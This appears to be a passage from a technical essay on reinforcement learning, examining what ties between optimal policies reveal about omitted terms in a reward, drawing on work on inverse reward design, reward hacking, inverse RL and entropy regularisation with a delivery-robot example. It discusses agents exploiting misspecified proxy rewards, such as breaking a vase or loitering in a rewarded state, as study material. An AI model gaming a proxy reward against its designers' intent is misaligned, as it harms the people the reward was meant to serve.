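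### Where the designer tested the reward

*Inverse Reward Design*, the source of the lava example, offers an explicit model of how designers choose rewards. The paper assumes that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by the intended reward, in the environment where the designer tests it:

$$\Pr(\text{proxy} \mid \text{intended reward}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{intended value of the resulting behaviour}).$$

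The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random.

We can apply a simplified version to the robot. Suppose the designer has only two candidate rewards, one with a vase penalty of 0.5 and one without it. The robot takes the best route under the reward it receives and tosses a fair coin if the routes tie. Let $\beta$ be 10, and suppose the designer is equally likely to care about the vase, with a penalty of 0.5, or not to care about it.

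If the designer cares about the vase and tests the robot in the first version of the building, leaving the vase out of the reward gives an average intended value of 0.65, since the robot breaks it half the time. Including the vase gives 0.9. The designer is therefore $e^{2.5}$, or about 12, times more likely to include the vase than to leave it out, and leaves it out with probability 7.6%. A designer who doesn't care about the vase gets 0.9 either way and leaves it out half the time.

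Someone finds the robot in the building with equal corridors, and its reward has a tie because it leaves out the vase. The chance that the designer left out the vase by mistake depends on where they tested the reward.

| Test building | Leaves the vase out, if they care | Leaves the vase out, if they don't | Chance that the tie comes from an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vase anywhere | 50% | 50% | 50% |
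| Equal routes, vase in one | 7.6% | 50% | 13% |
| Vase on the shorter route | 1.6% | 71% | 2.2% |

These percentages depend on the invented value of $\beta$, but the order of the rows makes sense. A designer who has watched the robot break vases and kept the reward probably doesn't mind. If the test building had no vase, the designer couldn't have noticed the problem. Similarly, in the lava example, the designer's test environments contain only grass and dirt, so rewards with and without a lava penalty produce the same behaviour. The same tie can therefore be good or poor evidence of an omission, depending on the reward's history.

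### Noise makes the optimum unique and specifies nothing

Suppose the designer of the first version reads the uniqueness theorem and adds an independent random amount between −0.001 and 0.001 to the value of each route. With probability 1, the robot now has a single optimal policy. With probability 0.5, that policy is to go south on every delivery. Averaged over the random amounts, the intended value is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$, the same as if the robot had tossed a coin to break the tie. The reward still omits the vase.

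*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures how much a proxy reward conveys about the intended reward by the mutual information between them, in bits. In the paper's model, a designer sends a message about the intended reward, and the proxy depends on the intended reward only through that message, so the mutual information can't exceed the message's length. Noise drawn independently of the designer's wishes adds no bits. The model allows ties under the proxy and breaks them by a fixed order of preference, which also doesn't depend on what the designer wants.

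If a designer draws the reward for each state-action pair independently from a continuous distribution, the optimal policy is unique with probability 1, even though the reward contains no information about what anyone wants. Marklund and colleagues call a reward uninformed if it contains no information about the intended reward or the environment, and give a randomly initialised neural network as an example. They argue that a very capable agent maximising an uninformed reward could do much more harm than one acting at random, such as a humanoid robot with an untrained policy, which would just fall over.

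A large margin between the best policy and the others is no more reassuring. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example with three states. The agent waits in a common state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and then returns to the common state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely. Suppose the goal's reward is 200 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, so repeating it earns $199/102$, or about 1.95 per step.

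Suppose the designer mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 10 because people value reaching it. Under this proxy, cycling earns about 2.06 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 10, so the agent stays. Its intended reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average. The designer chose a wrong number rather than leaving something out, but a check for ties or near-ties between these two behaviours would miss the mistake.

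### Do the tied policies differ in intended value?

The question that matters for a designer who finds a tie is whether the tied policies have different intended values. Let $J(\pi)$ be the intended value of a policy from the start state, and let $\Pi^*$ be the set of policies that are optimal under the proxy. The most that an agent can lose by following one of them is

$$\underbrace{\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi^*} J(\pi)}_{\text{loss even with the best tie-breaking}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi \in \Pi^*} J(\pi) - \min_{\pi \in \Pi^*} J(\pi)}_{\text{spread among tied policies}}.$$

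In the first version of the building, the loss is $0 + 0.5$. The best policy is among the tied ones, but the reward doesn't distinguish it from the others. In the second version, the loss is $0.41 + 0$ because the only optimal policy is wrong. In the third version, both terms are zero, so the designer can ignore the tie.

If we have the intended reward, we can compute the spread without listing every tied policy. We keep only the actions that are optimal under the proxy in each state, then solve this smaller MDP twice, once to maximise the intended reward and once to minimise it. For the five-by-five grid, this avoids comparing 65,536 policies.

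For example, suppose a vase stands in the central cell of that grid, and breaking it reduces the designer's return, measured from the far corner, by 0.1. Of the 70 shortest paths, 36 pass through the centre and 34 avoid it, so the spread is 0.1. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each tie enters the central cell with probability $6/16$ and loses 0.0375 on average. If the designer cares only about arriving quickly, the spread is zero.

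Designers usually don't have the intended reward written down, but they can compare two tied policies and judge the differences. One of the eight sanity checks that Knox and colleagues propose for reward functions uses this kind of judgment. If people agree that one course of events is better than another, the reward function should rank it higher. In the first version of the building, people who know about the heirloom would agree that north is better, so the proxy's tie would fail the check. The proxy in the second version also fails, even though there is no tie. In the third version, nobody has a preference, so the reward passes.

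### Reward hacking and simplification

The same question arises for policies that aren't optimal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which proved that any deterministic policy can be uniquely optimal, calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper also defines a simplification as a proxy that turns at least one strict preference of the intended reward into a tie, reverses no preference, and keeps all existing ties.

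Suppose the robot can also stop at the depot for a value of 0. In the first version of the building, the intended values of north, south and stopping are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, while the proxy values are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. The proxy is a simplification because it adds a tie between north and south without reversing the order of any pair. In the second version, the proxy ranks south above north while the intended reward ranks north above south, so the two rewards are hackable.

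A simplification can still lead to a bad result. In the first version, the robot can break the vase on every delivery while following an optimal policy for the proxy. Hackability requires the two rewards to rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so it doesn't cover the loss from choosing the worse of two policies that tie under the proxy. The proxy is no longer a simplification if the penalty for breaking the vase is more than 0.9, because stopping is then better than going south under the intended reward but worse under the proxy.

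The paper's example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows that hackability and ties can each occur without the other. The designer assigns a reward to each room, and the robot chooses which rooms to clean.

| Intended rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? | Optimal policies under the proxy | Their intended values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | 2 | 2 to 3 |
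| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | 1 | 5.5 |

In the first row, the proxy never reverses a preference, but the robot may leave the kitchen dirty. In the last row, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen alone is worth more (3 versus 2.5). Its only optimal policy is still the correct one, which is to clean all three rooms.

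These comparisons use deterministic policies. If the robot can also choose at random, the proxy in the first version of the building is no longer a simplification. Suppose the robot goes north with probability 0.6 and otherwise stops. This policy is worth 0.54 under both rewards. Going south is worth 0.9 under the proxy but 0.4 under the intended reward, so the two rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders.

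Theorem 1 in the paper shows that, among all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because we can take a policy that gives every action a positive probability and shift its visit distribution slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards agree on which shifts are improvements, some shift raises one value and lowers the other.

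Considering only good policies doesn't rule out reversals. Going north with probability 0.9 and otherwise stopping is worth 0.81 under both rewards, so it is within 0.1 of the best proxy value, and the reversal with south remains. Corollary 2 extends the theorem to policies within any positive distance of the proxy's optimum. No reversal is possible among policies that are exactly optimal under the proxy, because they all have the same proxy value. The only thing left to compare is how much their intended values differ.

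For finite sets of policies, including the set of all deterministic ones, the paper's Theorem 2 states the opposite, that some proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the intended reward or constant over the policies. The paper states this for any finite set with at least two different visit distributions, but it needs to exclude the case where all the distributions lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy can rank them the same way as the intended reward, which makes it equivalent, the opposite way, which makes it hackable, or equally, which makes it constant.

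The proof gradually changes the intended reward into one that reverses some preference, and stops at the first tie. We can do this with the robot by lowering the penalty for breaking the vase from 0.5 to −0.5, where the negative penalty rewards the robot for breaking it. In the first version of the building, north is better until the penalty reaches zero, where the routes tie, and south is better below zero. With a simplification of this kind, any further change in the same direction reverses a preference.

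The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict, perhaps too strict. Two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never produce one of those policies. For example, a robot trained to deliver parcels seems unlikely to settle on stopping 40% of the time. Still, the theorem shows that, over the set of all stationary policies, a proxy that ties two policies the true reward distinguishes must also reverse some preference, unless it ties every policy.

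### Ties that the designer wants

Some designers want a tie. Abel and colleagues treat a task as a set of acceptable policies and distinguish two ways for a reward to express that set. The strict way makes all the acceptable policies optimal and every other policy worse. The looser way requires only that each acceptable policy be better than each unacceptable one, so the acceptable policies can have different values.

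They also give an algorithm for finding a strict reward. It computes the visit distributions of the acceptable policies and of the unacceptable policies that differ from one of them in a single action. It then solves a linear program that makes the acceptable policies equal in value and maximises the margin between them and the others. If the designer of the third building accepts both corridors but doesn't want the robot to stop at the depot, the algorithm produces a reward with a tie. The tie reflects the designer's decision to accept both corridors, and breaking it would express a preference they don't have.

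A reward can have a single optimal policy even when the designer is equally happy with several. Suppose there are two states with two actions each, and every deterministic policy is acceptable except the one that always uses action 2. No reward makes only the three acceptable policies optimal, because they can't all be optimal unless the fourth is too. The looser criterion only requires every acceptable policy to be better than the unacceptable one, and a reward can meet it by giving more for action 1 than for action 2 in both states. The only optimal policy is then the one that always uses action 1.

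*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes exactly which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. Each state must have its own list of allowed actions, and the set must consist of all policies, including stochastic ones, that use only allowed actions. This condition is necessary because optimal policies have a product structure, and sufficient because a reward of 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest makes exactly those policies optimal.

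The "exclusive or" task, the earlier example in which an agent must use a different action in each of two states, fails this condition. The looser criterion doesn't help. If one of the two acceptable policies isn't optimal, then by standard policy improvement, changing its action in some single state gives a policy that is at least as good. But every such change produces a policy that uses the same action in both states, which is unacceptable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues add in their appendix that no choice of transition probabilities or discount rate makes this task expressible. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) uses it as an example of a task for which a single-number reward isn't enough.

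Rock, paper, scissors is a similar case. If a designer wants the agent to play each move with equal probability, the reward has to make all three moves optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out that "always play rock" is then optimal too. These policies differ in intended value, so the tie does show that a distinction is missing from the reward, but adding a term for the same states and actions can't supply it. For the "exclusive or" task, the designer could record the agent's first choice as part of the state and penalise a repetition, which changes the environment's description as well as the reward.

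Such tasks also arise at random. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. More sets could be expressed under the looser criterion than under the strict one, and sets of very dissimilar policies were harder to express. A reward that makes all the policies in a random set tie will often make some unacceptable policy tie with them.

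### The argument from narrow rewards

The best argument that a tie shows an omission in the reward starts from the warning in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a narrow objective may give no weight to anything outside the task. The paper adds that a designer can't list in advance every "vase" an agent might break, and that side effects are likely to be harmful on average because they disturb surroundings that people may have arranged to suit themselves.

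This is a reason to expect tied policies to differ in ways the designer hasn't considered. Suppose two tied routes through a real house differ in 50 ways, and each difference independently has a 2% chance of being something the designer cares about but forgot to include in the reward. The chance that at least one difference matters is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. If the routes differ in only five ways, it is about 10%. A tie between two routes through a cluttered house therefore deserves more suspicion than a tie between two paths across an empty grid.

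But the same calculation applies to policies that don't tie. In the second version of the building, the routes could also differ in 50 ways, and those differences matter just as much when the proxy reward is higher for the shorter route. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also warns that an agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task, and in that case the optimum is unique. If the north corridor used slightly more electricity, giving the south corridor an advantage of 0.001, the robot would break the vase every time instead of half the time. The argument is a good reason to distrust narrow rewards, whether or not they have ties.

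A tie does make some omissions easier to fix. Turner proposes penalizing an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, as a general guard against side effects the designer didn't foresee. If such a penalty applies to breaking the vase but not to the north route, any positive amount sends the robot north in the first version of the building, and the robot gives up no delivery reward. In the second version, the penalty has to exceed 0.09, measured from the depot, and the delivery arrives one step later.

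## What does optimal behaviour reveal about the reward behind it?

The delivery robot's designer can read its reward function and calculate whether the two corridors are equally good. Someone who only watches the robot has to infer the reward from its behaviour. Suppose this observer knows the environment, the discount rate and that the robot behaves optimally, and sees it take the north corridor on every delivery. The observer still can't tell whether the south corridor is worse or just as good.

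One reward can have many optimal policies when actions tie. One policy can also be optimal for many rewards, even without ties. The building with three doors has six deterministic policies but infinitely many reward functions, and each policy is the only optimal one for every reward in a cone of rewards on state-action pairs. An observer therefore can't work out the reward by seeing the policy, although a designer who has the reward can work out the policy.

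### Which rewards fit a policy?

For inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring a reward from behaviour, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published a condition in 2000 that identifies all the rewards for which a given policy $\pi$ is optimal. For rewards on states, it requires that

$$\big(P_{s,\pi(s)} - P_{s,a}\big)\,(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r \;\ge\; 0$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. Here $P_{s,a}$ is the row of probabilities for the next state, and $P^\pi$ is the matrix of these rows when the agent follows $\pi$. The product $(I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r$ lists the values of $\pi$ from each state, so the condition compares the expected value of the next state under two actions.

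*From Optimal Actions to World Models* gives a short proof that a policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when no other action in any state would do better than the one it chooses. The immediate reward depends only on the state, so it cancels when two actions in the same state are compared. If the chosen action is strictly better than every alternative in every state, $\pi$ is the only optimal policy. If $\pi$ is optimal and an alternative does equally well in some state, both actions are optimal there.

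Take the two rooms of the building, where an agent in room 1 can stay or cross to room 2, which it can never leave. The observer sees it cross. At a discount rate of 0.9, room 2 is worth $10R_2$ and room 1 is worth $R_1 + 9R_2$ under this policy. The condition is then

$$10R_2 - (R_1 + 9R_2) \ge 0, \quad\text{or}\quad R_2 \ge R_1.$$

Half of all pairs of rewards satisfy this. The pairs $(0.3, 0.5)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-5, -4.9)$ all fit, and so does any constant reward, such as $(1, 1)$, under which staying would be just as good. Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and Russell with the extreme case that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy. An observer therefore cannot rule out, however long they watch, that the agent has a reward under which all its actions are equally good.

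For rewards on state-action pairs, there is a formula that generates every reward that fits. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, use it in a slightly different notation. Choose any number $V(s)$ for each state and any shortfall $G(s,a) \ge 0$ for each action the policy doesn't take. For the actions it does take, set $G$ to zero. Then

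$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') - G(s,a)$$

is a reward for which the policy is optimal. The numbers $V$ are its optimal values, and $G$ is the amount by which each other action falls short.

For the agent that crosses, we could choose values of 5 for room 1 and 2 for room 2, with a shortfall of 0.1 for staying in room 1. Crossing then earns 3.2, staying in room 2 earns 0.2 per step, and staying in room 1 earns 0.4. Values of −7 and 30 would work equally well, so we can't infer either room's value from the agent's choice to cross. We can infer only that the shortfall isn't negative. If it is zero, crossing and staying in room 1 are tied.

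For a deterministic policy, the formula has as many free parameters as there are state-action pairs, so the policy's cone of rewards has full dimension. Lazzati and Metelli divide rewards into those with one optimal policy and those with several, and the second group has zero volume in the cone.

An observer who starts with a continuous prior over rewards on state-action pairs, and sees the robot go north, will conclude with probability 1 that north is strictly better than south. This conclusion is wrong if the robot's reward counts only deliveries. The mistake comes from the prior, which gave ties zero probability.

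Some policies reveal more about the reward than others. In one of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, the agent can stay in the first room or cross to the second, where it has two ways of staying. Suppose the four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the discount rate is close to 1. Staying in the first room is optimal only if its reward is higher than both rewards in the second room, which has probability 1/3. A policy that stays in the first room and makes a particular choice in the second is therefore optimal for only 1/6 of reward functions, while one that crosses and makes the same choice is optimal for 1/3. So a uniform prior over reward functions makes some policies more likely to be optimal than others, and an observer learns more from seeing the agent stay in the first room than from seeing it cross.

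### Changes to the reward that preserve the optimal policies

Skalse and colleagues describe the observer's uncertainty using reward transformations, which turn one reward function into another. If a transformation never changes what the observer sees, no amount of data can distinguish the original reward from the transformed one.

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number preserves the optimal policies, as does potential-based shaping. A transformation that preserves only the order of the rewards may change them. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or 2 one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. Waiting is better, because it is worth 1.8. If we replace the 2 with 1.05, the order of the rewards is the same, but waiting is worth 0.945, so taking 1 now is better. If we replace the 2 with $1/0.9$, the two options tie.

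Another transformation, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, applies when the reward can depend on the next state as well as the action. It changes the rewards for the different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. For example, suppose the robot's north door sticks one time in a hundred. We could add 0.01 to the reward whenever the door opens and subtract 0.99 whenever it sticks. The expected change is $0.99 \times 0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0$, so every action keeps its value.

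But the average stays the same only while the door keeps sticking at that rate. If someone repairs the door, both routes are worth 0.9 under the original reward, but north is worth 0.91 under the altered reward. The routes then tie under one reward but not the other, even though no observer could tell the two rewards apart in the old building. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that if the transition probabilities change for every state-action pair, redistribution could make any policy look optimal in the new environment.

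A learner that has to act in a new environment must still choose one of the rewards that fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli propose averaging over a bounded set of them. They show that for a deterministic policy the average, after rescaling, is 1 for the action the observed agent took in each state it visited and 0 for any other action there. If the agent is a robot that goes north, this average makes north the only optimal route, even if another route was equally good under the original reward.

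### Seeing one optimal policy and seeing all of them

So far the observer has seen one optimal policy, without knowing how the agent chose it. Seeing the whole set of optimal policies would show the observer which actions tie for best. Skalse and colleagues show that a single policy can carry the same information if it is "maximally supportive", meaning it gives positive probability to every optimal action. The observer must also know that the agent chooses its policy this way.

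| What the observer knows | What follows about the corridors |
|---|---|
| The robot always goes north | North is at least as good as south |
| The robot sometimes goes north and sometimes south | They tie |
| The robot always goes north, and it uses every optimal action | North is strictly better |

The second row holds only if the robot is perfectly optimal, because an agent that makes mistakes can also alternate between unequal routes.

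In the five-by-five grid, an observer who sees any one of the 65,536 deterministic optimal policies learns only inequalities that the reward must satisfy, and the rewards that satisfy them fill a region with all 78 dimensions of the reward space. Seeing the whole set of optimal policies adds 16 exact equations, one for each tie, which reduces the region to 62 dimensions.

Skalse and colleagues argue that wrongly assuming maximal support has mild consequences if the aim is to compute an optimal policy. An observer who makes this mistake about the robot will learn a reward that makes north strictly better. A new robot trained on that reward will go north, which is optimal under the original reward too. The mistake matters more if the building changes. Suppose the learned reward includes a penalty of 0.5 for going south, and the north route later becomes two steps longer. South is now better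 under the original reward, at 0.9 against 0.729 for north, but it is worth only 0.4 under the learned reward, so the robot still goes north.

An observer who sees only the agent's path has even less information. Suppose an agent starts in the hall of the building, uses door 2 and stays in room 2, where it earns 0.5 per step. Using door 2 is worth 4.5 if the door itself earns nothing. The observer never sees what the agent would do in room 1, where staying might earn 100 per step. Room 1 would then be worth 1,000, so the reward for using door 1 would have to be −895.5 or lower to explain why the agent avoids it. Skalse and colleagues note that rewards outside the visited states are otherwise almost unconstrained.

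### Tied rewards are limits of untied ones

An observer who sees only an optimal policy can't tell a reward with several optimal policies from a nearby reward for which that policy is the only optimal one. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* proves that such a nearby reward always exists when rewards can depend on both state and action. In this setting, a reward makes a deterministic policy $\pi$ optimal if and only if it is the limit of a sequence of rewards that make $\pi$ the only optimal policy.

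The proof uses the same small bonus that breaks ties, adding $\varepsilon$ to the reward for the action that $\pi$ takes in each state. Following $\pi$ collects the bonus at every step, so its value rises by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ from every state. Departing from $\pi$ once loses one bonus, so the gap between $\pi$'s action and any other action grows by $\varepsilon$. For the delivery robot, a bonus of 0.01 for the actions of "north" makes north worth $0.9 + 0.1 = 1$ and south worth $0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99$. As the bonus shrinks to zero, the reward approaches the original one, where the routes tie. Giving the bonus to "south" instead produces another sequence of rewards with the same limit.

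Conversely, suppose a sequence of rewards converges to some limit, and $\pi$ is the only optimal policy for each reward in the sequence. Values change continuously with the reward, so $\pi$ is still optimal at the limit, although other policies may do equally well there.

The lemma fails when rewards depend only on states, because the designer can't give a bonus to an action. Lazzati and Metelli describe an environment with two states, where the agent can either stay in its current state or switch to the other. Switching is optimal only if the other state is at least as valuable as the current one. Always switching is therefore optimal only if the two states have equal value, which requires equal rewards. Staying is then optimal too, so always switching is never the only optimal policy.

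In this environment, an observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state, and sees an optimal agent always switch, can conclude that the two rewards are tied. If the reward might also depend on the action, a small bonus for switching would explain the same behaviour without a tie.

### What tied rewards add about the environment

The limit lemma also applies to an observer who chooses the rewards but doesn't know the transition probabilities. Suppose this observer can give an optimal agent any reward on state-action pairs and see every optimal action in each state. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* shows that the observer learns nothing more from tied rewards, those with more than one optimal policy, than from rewards with a unique one. If two environments have the same optimal policy for every reward with a unique optimum, they also have the same optimal actions for every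 tied reward. This is because an action is optimal at a tied reward exactly when some policy that uses it is uniquely optimal for rewards arbitrarily close by.

The machine from the earlier example earns 1 per step while it works and breaks down with probability 0.1. The first repair method succeeds 60% of the time and the second 50%. Suppose each attempt with the first method now reduces the reward by $c$, while the second has no penalty. If the agent uses the second method, a working machine is worth 1.5625 more than a broken one. The first method's extra 10% chance of success is therefore worth $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1.5625$, or about 0.1406. The agent uses the first method when $c$ is below this threshold and the second when it is above. An observer can locate the threshold as precisely as they like by watching the agent's choices at values of $c$ on either side. Testing the exact value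 at which the methods tie would reveal nothing new.

Even so, the observer can't recover the machine's probabilities. Suppose another machine breaks down with probability 0.2, and its repair methods succeed 50% and 40% of the time. Whatever the agent does, this machine is 10 percentage points less likely than the first to be working at the next step. This changes the expected return by the same amount for every action, so the two machines have the same optimal actions for every reward on state-action pairs. The paper describes all environments that share their optimal actions in this way. For this machine, which has three unknown probabilities, they form a two-dimensional family, so the optimal actions for every possible reward together determine only one number.

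Rewards that depend on the next state can distinguish the two machines. Suppose a successful repair by the first method earns 0.4, a failed one earns −0.6, and everything else earns 0. On the first machine, the first method averages $0.6 \times 0.4 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0$, so the two methods tie. On the second machine it averages −0.1, so only the second method is optimal. The paper's proof uses rewards of this kind, but here too the observer can tell the machines apart without a tie. If success earns 0.41 and failure earns −0.59, only the first method is optimal on the first machine, and only the second method is optimal on the second.

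These results assume that the observer can try every reward, and the paper does not establish how much a finite selection would reveal. They also require rewards that can distinguish actions. If door 1 in the building had a duplicate, every reward on states would produce a tie in the hall, and an observer who ignored tied rewards would have no data. An observer who kept them could learn that the two actions in room 1 have different consequences, because the agent would stay there when room 1's reward was higher than room 2's and leave when it was lower.

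## Can a tie be detected in a trained agent?

An observer who knows that an agent is perfectly optimal can recognise a tie when the agent sometimes goes north and sometimes south. Nobody can assume that a trained agent is optimal, because its policy comes from a finite amount of training, often in an environment too large to compute $Q^*$ exactly. The only evidence is then the agent's behaviour, the reward it receives, and how it changes after retraining.

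### What an agent's choices reveal

A tie may not be visible in an agent's behaviour. Many programs act greedily, meaning they take the action with the highest estimated value, and they break ties by taking whichever action comes first in the list. If "north" comes before "south", the delivery robot goes north every time, although both corridors are worth 0.9.

An agent's greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, can also keep changing without a tie. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) studied DQN, which trains a neural network to estimate action values, on Atari video games. A single network update changed the greedy action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update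 still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

Ties between equally good actions don't seem to explain most of the switching. When Schaul and colleagues gave the agent all 18 controller actions in every game, which made many of them redundant, the rate hardly changed, and most switches were between actions that weren't equivalent. A learning rule that widens action gaps, of the kind *Increasing the Action Gap* argues for, reduced the switching substantially, and replacing the deep network with a linear one reduced it dramatically. So a switch often means only that the network's estimates moved by more than the gap between them.

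Some agents choose at random by design. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus to the reward for unpredictable choices, multiplied by a number called the temperature. The best policy for this combined objective gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the temperature and $Q$ includes future bonuses. If electricity lowers the value of the north corridor to 0.89, the action gap is 0.01. At a temperature of 0.1, the robot goes south with probability

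$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.01/0.1}} \approx 52.5\%$$

and north with probability 47.5%. An observer would need to watch about 1,500 deliveries to estimate this split to within 2.5 percentage points, which is the difference between it and a fair coin.

The table gives the probability of the better action for other gaps and temperatures.

| Action gap | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.01 | Temperature 0.001 |
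|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 73.1% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The split depends only on the ratio of the gap to the temperature, so an observer who doesn't know the temperature can't work out the gap from the split.

Tied actions don't always get equal probabilities either. Suppose each corridor ends in two doors. In the south corridor both doors lead to the customer, but in the north corridor one leads to a dead end. The corridors still tie at 0.9, but in the south the robot can get an extra entropy bonus by choosing a door at random. At the depot, that bonus adds $0.9\,\tau \ln 2$ to the value of going south. Dividing by the temperature leaves $0.9 \ln 2$, so the odds in favour of south are $2^{0.9}$, about 1.87 to 1. The robot goes south about 65% of the time, however low the temperature.

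*Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result behind this example. The agent is penalised for departing from a reference policy, which amounts to an entropy bonus if the reference chooses uniformly at random. At any positive temperature, exactly one policy is optimal for the regularised objective, even if the reward has ties. In a finite MDP, as the temperature falls to zero, this policy converges to the reward-optimal policy with the smallest penalty.

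They also propose a way to treat tied actions equally. The learner estimates action values at one temperature and acts at another, and the first must shrink faster than the second. If the robot estimates values at 0.01 and acts at 0.1, it goes south 51.6% of the time, and this approaches 50% as both temperatures fall. With a uniform reference, the limiting policy gives every optimal action the same probability. It is therefore maximally supportive, which lets an observer identify ties from that policy alone. But a real agent has a positive temperature, at which a small gap in action values looks much like a tie.

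### Near-ties are common even when ties are not

When the rewards of the building's two rooms were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they were within 0.01 of each other about 2% of the time. In general, the pairs of rewards that differ by at least $\varepsilon$ form two triangles in the unit square, with a total area of $(1-\varepsilon)^2$. The probability of a smaller difference is therefore

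$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 2\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2.$$

Suppose an agent chooses once among $k$ actions whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. The probability that the action gap, the difference between the best two rewards, is below $\varepsilon$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$. This is 19% for two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and 9.6% for ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

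Larger environments are likely to contain near-ties. In 100 independent states with two actions each, the chance that at least one state has a gap below 0.01 is $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. We should therefore expect a trained agent to be almost indifferent between actions in some state even when its reward is drawn at random, with no structure and nothing deliberately left out.

### How large a reward error can a unique optimum survive?

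Near-ties matter because a small error in the reward can reverse them. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses how the optimal policy responds to such errors and uses the results to interpret failures of language models. The analysis starts with a standard bound on $Q^*$. Suppose that no reward changes by more than $\delta$, and let $D$ be the largest resulting change in any optimal action value. An action's value consists of its reward, which changes by at most $\delta$, and the discounted value of the next state, which changes by at most $\gamma D$. So $D \le \delta + \gamma D$, which gives

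$$D \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, this is the $10\delta$ bound used earlier. In that example, a policy with an action gap of 1 stayed uniquely optimal when errors were below 0.05.

The same reasoning gives a safe margin for any action gap. In the worst case, the best action loses $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ and its closest rival gains the same amount. If $g$ is the smallest action gap in any state, the best action remains best everywhere as long as

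$$\delta < \frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}.$$

With a discount rate of 0.9 and a gap of 0.1, the margin is $0.1 \times 0.1 / 2 = 0.005$. A reward error smaller than this cannot change the optimal policy. The margin falls to 0.0005 at a discount rate of 0.99, because errors accumulate over more steps, and it is zero when there is a tie.

The bound is exact for some problems. Suppose one action leads to a route that earns 0.51 per step forever, another leads to a route that earns 0.50, and the two routes share no states. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 5.1 and 5.0, so the gap is 0.1. Lowering every reward on the better route by 0.005 and raising every reward on the other by 0.005 makes both worth 5.05.

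Other problems can tolerate larger reward errors. The delivery robot's two routes end in the same finished state, so an error in that state's reward affects both equally. Only the rewards for the first two steps can favour one route, and their combined weight is $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. If the routes had a gap of 0.1, the robot's optimal policy would remain optimal under any error below $0.1/3.8$, or about 0.026, which is about five times the general margin.

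A designer can also use the formula to find how large the action gaps must be for a given reward error. If each reward may be wrong by 0.01 and the discount rate is 0.9, the bound guarantees the optimal choice only when all action gaps are above 0.2. With smaller gaps, the choice may still be right.

### The optimal policy jumps at a tie

Values change gradually with the reward, but policies may not. Xu proves that any rule for selecting one deterministic optimal policy is discontinuous at a reward with tied actions. The proof raises the optimal value of one tied action by a small amount $\varepsilon$, then works back from the new values to a reward function, as in the earlier formula for every reward that fits a policy. The new reward differs from the old one by at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, but the favoured action is now the only optimal one in that state. Because the robot never returns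 to the depot, adding $\varepsilon$ to its reward for going south is enough to break the tie.

Choosing at random doesn't remove the jump. Xu shows that if the rule divides the probability equally among $m$ tied actions, an arbitrarily small change can move $(m-1)/m$ of it. That share is half for a robot that tosses a coin between the corridors, and three quarters with four tied actions. Unequal probabilities don't remove the jump either. A tiny bonus for south makes the probability of going south 1 and a tiny bonus for north makes it 0, so no probability at the tie is close to both.

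The jump barely lowers the reward the agent receives, but in the building with the forgotten heirloom it can lower the intended value from 0.9 to 0.4.

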